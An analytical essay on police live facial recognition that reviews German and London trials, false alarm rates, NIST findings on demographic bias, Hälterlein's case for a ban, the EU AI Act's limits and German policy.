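Critics often cite about 600 false alarms a day. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* gives this figure alongside a rate of one in 200. The MPs had calculated it by applying a rate of 0.67% to an assumed 90,000 station users. The test cameras recorded about 26,000 people a day, which at the same rate gives about 174 false alarms. The figure of 600 is therefore a projection that assumes every station user passes a camera. It is still plausible, because the Federal Police's own example for OR mode, with 15 cameras and 15,000 people a day, came to 1,020 false alarms.

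### What the police answered

The government's main reply was that the system only raises an alarm and an officer decides, so nothing happens to the passer-by if the officer sees that the two faces differ. The government also said that people watching monitors lose concentration after about 20 minutes, so software that signals when to look could help.

The government's defence is reasonable in principle, but it depends on officers recognising false alarms. When the MPs asked how well officers had done this at Südkreuz, the government answered that it had not been part of the test. The London results are not encouraging. Even if officers recognised 90% of the 340 false alarms in the example, they would stop 34 innocent people a day at one station.

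The government also defended OR mode for exceptional situations, such as the search for a suspect after a terrorist attack. This argument is stronger, because police may sensibly accept hundreds of false alarms for a few hours to find one dangerous person and still reject the same setting for everyday use.

The way officials declared the trial a success is harder to defend. Eireiner points out, and Hälterlein repeats, that the interior ministry had not specified beforehand what would count as success. According to FIfF (2018), a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, the minister, Thomas de Maizière, extended the trial at the end of 2017 and announced, while it was still running, that he planned to introduce the technology nationwide. His ministry had by then published a hit rate above 70% and a false positive rate below 1%.

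When asked whether those rates amounted to success, the Bundesministerium des Innern replied in *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung* (2018) that success did not depend on recognition rates alone. The aim had been to find out whether the systems offered significant added value for police work, and in the ministry's opinion they did. The ministry gave no measure of added value, and the trial could not have supplied one because it involved no wanted persons, arrests or officers responding to alerts.

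De Maizière's successor, Horst Seehofer, announced in October 2018 that "broad implementation is now possible", as DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) reports. The following month, the government told parliament that it had not yet formed an opinion on the final report's conclusions. In January 2020 the ministry postponed facial recognition at stations and airports and decided to expand ordinary video surveillance.

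### Has the street caught up?

The two trials used software from 2016 to 2019. Hälterlein published in April 2024 but doesn't mention a newer British test. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, examined the live system used by the London and South Wales police. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. In the example with 100,000 passers-by and ten wanted persons, it would find about nine of the ten and raise about 17 false alarms with the larger list or about two with the smaller one.

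The Metropolitan Police's own figures are better still. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces, received about 2,000 alerts and classed ten as false, or roughly one for every 300,000 faces. It made 962 arrests. Algorithms have also improved in NIST's tests, and the best now miss well under 1% of people when they search large collections of good mugshots.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch has published a very different number for London, counting 175 matches since 2016, of which 150 were false (85.7%, although the group prints 84.7%). However, most of these matches come from the trial years. The ten trial deployments alone produced 150 matches, 96 of them at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 with an algorithm that the police soon replaced.

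The group's other objection still matters. Its observers saw that officers did not stop everyone who triggered an alert, and the police sometimes recorded these unstopped matches as true without further verification. If that still happens, ten false alerts is too low a count. But the true number would have to be vastly higher to match the results of 2019.

Hälterlein's claim that little has changed outside the laboratory therefore no longer holds for false alarms in London, and it was already doubtful when he made it. His point that accuracy depends on the setting has held up better. The London police choose their threshold, watchlist and camera locations, and a force that chose differently could get much worse results from the same software. The Met's count also leaves out wanted people who walked past without an alert.

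In July 2025, Frankfurt's police began using live facial recognition in the district around the main station to look for a small number of people. This kind of use produces the fewest false alarms. At the rate the National Physical Laboratory measured, a system searching for ten faces would wrongly flag about one passer-by in six million. But with so few people on the list, the cameras may run for months before anyone on it walks past.

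## Ethics codes, legal limits and the case for a ban

More accurate software would not satisfy Hälterlein. In the second half of his 2024 article in Bürgerrechte & Polizei/CILIP, he argues that police facial recognition has discriminatory effects that technical improvement cannot prevent. His argument has five steps:

1. The software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.
2. To balance their training data, developers have to sort faces by "race" and gender, which builds disputed social categories into the technology.
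3. Police can use even a fair system unfairly.
4. Voluntary ethics codes weaken the demand for binding law.
5. Only an extensive ban protects citizens.

### Who gets the false matches

Hälterlein takes his evidence on group differences from a NIST report, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs, and most performed differently across groups. False positives varied most. CPO Magazine's *NIST Face Recognition Study Finds That Algorithms Vary Greatly* reports that, in good photographs, they were 10 to 100 times as common for African and East Asian faces as for white ones. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots produced more false positives for African American women.

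Even a tenfold difference in false alarm rates matters on a busy street. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, and a tenth of them belong to a minority. If the system wrongly flags one in 1,000 people from the minority and one in 10,000 from the majority, it flags ten innocent people from the minority and nine from the majority. The minority therefore gets more than half of the false alarms.

Hälterlein overstates the finding when he writes that misses followed the same pattern. In the mugshots, the software most often missed Asian and Native American people. Black Americans had a higher risk of a false match, but the software did not miss them more often than it missed white Americans.

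He also says the reason was "simply" that white male faces dominated the training data. NIST did not test this, and HSToday quotes Grother as saying the study did not explore causes. Algorithms developed in Asia did not produce the same excess of false positives for East Asian faces, which gives Hälterlein's explanation some support. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which covers later tests, attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity and says misses depend strongly on image quality. A camera that underexposes dark skin will cause misses even if the training data are balanced. Training data are probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it.

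The same NIST report also contains evidence that better technology can help. Some developers had submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable group differences in false positives, according to a summary at Explore AI Ethics (2019). Group differences also depend on the threshold. In its test of the London system, the National Physical Laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds the system wrongly flagged Black people more often. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten recorded false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are a good reason to keep recording false alerts by ethnic group.

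### Sorting faces to balance the data

To balance a set of photographs, someone has to assign each face to a predefined group. Hälterlein objects that this treats "race" and gender as biological facts, even when people do it carefully. The categories are also crude. NIST, for example, uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which puts a Black and a white Londoner in the same group if both were born in Britain.

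However, the objection also applies to his own evidence. He knows about the unequal error rates because NIST sorted people into groups, and without such sorting a police force could deny that its system discriminates. The categories also matter less in training than he suggests. Developers use them to choose photographs, but the network learns to tell individuals apart and doesn't have to label anybody's "race" or gender. His criticism applies better to software that guesses these traits from a face.

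The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it forbids systems that use people's bodily features to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation.

### A fair system in unfair hands

As his example of unfair use, Hälterlein writes that police in India retrained facial recognition software with pictures of Bollywood actors, because the original training data mostly showed white people, and then used it to watch Muslim minorities. His source is a 2022 blog post about the Delhi police. He gives no figures on whom the system flagged or what happened to them, so the example illustrates that such use is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

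The reasoning is sound, though. If police put cameras only in Muslim districts, or fill the watchlist with Muslim protesters, fewer errors will make the system better at singling out Muslims. But police can also discriminate with patrol cars and identity checks, and nobody proposes to ban those. A ban on facial recognition needs a further reason, such as scale, since a camera can scan thousands of faces in an hour and an officer can check only a few dozen people in a shift.

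The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for alleged shoplifters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that bad matches led staff to confront customers, ban some of them and search an 11-year-old girl, and that this disproportionately affected non-white neighbourhoods. Regulators found higher false positive rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. These unequal errors and the unequal use of the technology made each other worse. Regulators barred the company from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

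### Ethics codes and binding law

Hälterlein acknowledges that criticism has had some effect. In 2020, IBM said it would stop offering facial recognition for police purposes, and Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its product. He adds that several US cities and California banned police use in 2021. However, California's law covered only body cameras, took effect in 2020 and expired in 2023.

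Hälterlein worries more about voluntary codes of conduct, in which manufacturers promise, for example, to train their systems on more representative data. He argues that such promises can make binding rules seem unnecessary, and that the hope for unbiased data takes the place of a ban on discriminatory use.

The European Commission did eventually propose a binding law, in 2021, after first relying on an expert group's recommendations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes this as a change "from soft to hard law", made because voluntary self-regulation offered inadequate protection. Ethics codes may still have delayed or softened the law, and Hälterlein claims only that there is a risk.

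Binding law may not remove the problem he has in mind either. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) warn in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that the EU's approach to AI risks regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gain influence over their regulator.

### What the AI Act forbids

Hälterlein was writing about the political compromise of December 2023. The final Act became law in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 deals with *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by bodily features such as the face. Police may not do this live in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

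- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

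The Commission's draft had slightly different exceptions, which Bauer (2021) summarises in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung im öffentlichen Raum*. It allowed searches for missing children but not for missing adults, and it took its list of crimes from the European arrest warrant, which covers 32 categories. Lawmakers widened the exception for missing people and narrowed the one for crimes.

A court or an independent authority has to approve each live use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. Each member state has to pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it may set stricter rules. A country can also keep the full ban that the European Parliament asked for in 2023.

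The rules for searching recorded images are much looser:

| | Live identification in public | Search of recorded images |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule for police | forbidden, with three exceptions | allowed as a high-risk use |
| Approval | in advance; in emergencies, application within 24 hours | in advance or within 48 hours |
| Putting a name to an unknown suspect | only for the listed crimes | no approval needed if the search rests on objective facts linked to the crime |

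This order of priorities is questionable. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches in the United States by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Her arrest followed a search with a recorded image, a use that the EU regulates less strictly.

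### Germany moves towards more use

The coalition that governed Germany from 2021 had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through EU law. After the AI Act fell short of that, the *Offener Brief* from the civil liberties group Humanistische Union called on the Bundestag to use the option of stricter national rules to ban all remote biometric identification.

After a knife attack in Solingen in August 2024, the government instead supported new police powers, including a new section 98d of the Code of Criminal Procedure that would let investigators compare biometric data from a case, such as a suspect's photograph, with publicly accessible images on the internet. In *Gesichtserkennung Stoppen. Jetzt!* (2024), an alliance of civil society organisations demanded a ban without exceptions on live and retrospective recognition. The Bundestag passed the bill in October 2024,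 but the Bundesrat, which represents the states, refused its consent. The present coalition took up the plan again in its 2025 agreement, and section 98d is still a proposal.

Section 98d may conflict with another part of Article 5, which forbids AI systems that build or expand face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. No program can compare a face with billions of web pictures on the spot, so somebody has to collect and process the pictures first, including those of people whom nobody suspects. This is true even of a search for one suspect, which supporters can argue is not indiscriminate. The police must either build the collection themselves, which comes close to what the Act forbids, or depend on a company that has done so.

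German states have gone ahead with live facial recognition. Hesse changed its police law at the end of 2024, and Frankfurt's police started their searches the following summer. Baden-Württemberg's coalition wants to follow. The campaign Reclaim Your Face had predicted that the Act's exceptions would legitimise the technology and increase its use, and events in Germany fit this. However, German police were testing facial recognition long before the Act, so the Act can't be the only cause of the increase.

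### A ban or regulated use?

Hälterlein concludes that facial recognition would bring no extra security, only more unfounded police checks with highly discriminatory effects. On that view, no benefit offsets the loss of liberty. But the newer London figures make it hard to maintain that the technology brings no extra security.

A better argument for a ban doesn't depend on errors. Even a perfect live system would measure the face of everyone who passes, and people on their way to a demonstration or a clinic can't know who is on the watchlist that day or who will be on it next year. Hälterlein mentions the threat to civil rights at the start of his article but builds most of his case on mistakes and discrimination. Better software weakens that case but strengthens the argument from mass scanning, because fewer people go unrecognised.

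He also moves too quickly from the claim that better technology is not enough to the conclusion that only a ban will do, since lawmakers could permit the technology under strict conditions. In *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung* (2025), the legal scholar Johanna Hahn examines how German police have used facial recognition for about two decades to identify unknown suspects. She argues that they have no legal basis for this and proposes one. *Polizeiliche Gesichtserkennung*, a study of the human rights issues, sets out the constitutional and European requirements that any such law would have to meet.

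In *Facial recognition*, Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber ask whether the technology needs new rules or a ban. They point out that its uses range from unlocking a phone to much more intrusive ones. Hälterlein's "extensive ban on the technology" would have to specify which uses it covers.

Regulated use is easiest to defend for a search like Frankfurt's, with very few faces on the list. A law could require a judge's order, a serious crime, a high threshold and published tests for each ethnic group. Police might then find an abducted child while stopping hardly anyone by mistake, and a complete ban would rule that out. Moderate critics also want a trained person to assess every match. Hälterlein connects this demand with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, although a separate EU directive covers police work.

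Regulation only helps if the police follow it and parliaments leave it in place. If Hahn is right, German police acted without a legal basis for twenty years. In Mannheim, the state government now plans to drop the promised limit on facial recognition. A ban can also be repealed, but checking whether a city has any such cameras is much easier than checking whether officers have used them only for the permitted purposes. Hälterlein doesn't give this reason, although it is the strongest practical one for his position.

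### "AI made in Germany"

The German government set out its general approach to AI in a national strategy in 2018. In *Imagining and Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hälterlein analyses this strategy as a way of both imagining and governing AI, and calls the approach ordoliberal.

Ordoliberalism is a German school of economic thought that shaped the country's social market economy after the Second World War. Its supporters want the state to set and enforce the rules of the market without directing production. They would have it break up a cartel, for example, but let companies decide what cars to build. Wörsdörfer (2023), in *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists open markets, liability, limits on market power and the rule of law among the principles of a revised ordoliberalism.

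Gareth Dale criticises two competing readings of the school. One, shared by Michel Foucault, groups it with neoliberalism, and the other treats it as a "Third Way" between laissez-faire and state planning.

The strategy's contents make Hälterlein's label plausible. According to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), Germany wants to become one of the world's leading locations for AI and to make "Artificial Intelligence Made in Germany" a globally recognised mark of quality. The products are supposed to stand out for being trustworthy, "human centered" and respectful of data protection. In this imaginary, strict rules help sell the product. It is also a way of governing in which the state provides research, rules and a good reputation, and companies compete within that framework.

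Risk-based regulation fits this approach well. The AI Act forbids a few uses, imposes duties on high-risk ones and leaves most of the rest to the market. Under it, companies may generally sell facial recognition to police if they meet the conditions. Hälterlein's ban would take it off the market. One can support that ban and still accept risk-based regulation for other kinds of AI, since the Act itself contains prohibitions.

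The label doesn't fit everything the German state does. The strategy also promised a hundred new professorships and "lighthouse applications" in climate and environmental protection, and the research ministry's security programme pays firms to develop particular products. Schneider, in *Germany's Industrial strategy 2030, EU competition policy*, describes a shift in early 2019 towards a more selective and interventionist industrial policy, which domestic opponents weakened.

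Bareis and Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of Germany, China, the United States and France, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable while imagining different national futures. In *The making of AI society*, Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021) compared the German government's vision of AI with news coverage and concluded that the government uses this vision strategically to uphold the status quo.

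That conclusion is compatible with Hälterlein's, because the social market economy is a large part of the German status quo. But the two readings imply different responses when an established industry needs help that would distort competition. A government defending the status quo would give the help, while an ordoliberal one would refuse. The 2019 industrial strategy suggests a government defending the status quo, though the resistance to it suggests that ordoliberal ideas still had influential supporters.

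### Can a person keep control?

Both the AI Act and the moderate critics rely on people to catch the software's mistakes, but Hälterlein and Weber (2024), in *Meaningful Human Control and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, doubt that people can do this with weapons. They examine a demonstration program for FCAS, a planned European air combat system, in which the software labels a vehicle as an enemy air defence system with a probability of 83%. Checking every such result would lose the speed that automation was supposed to provide, but without a check the operator has to trust the software. They argue that even with enough time, the operator couldn't understand how a neural network reached its result, so human autonomy in such decisions is largely an illusion. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, are more hopeful and propose principles that would specify what "meaningful human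 control" requires. Face matches are easier to check in one respect, because an officer can compare two photographs or ask for identification without understanding the network. In the London trials, though, identity checks exposed wrong matches only after officers had stopped the wrong people. The AI Act requires two trained people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for the police. A second person may also help less than expected, because research cited by Hälterlein and Weber shows that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.
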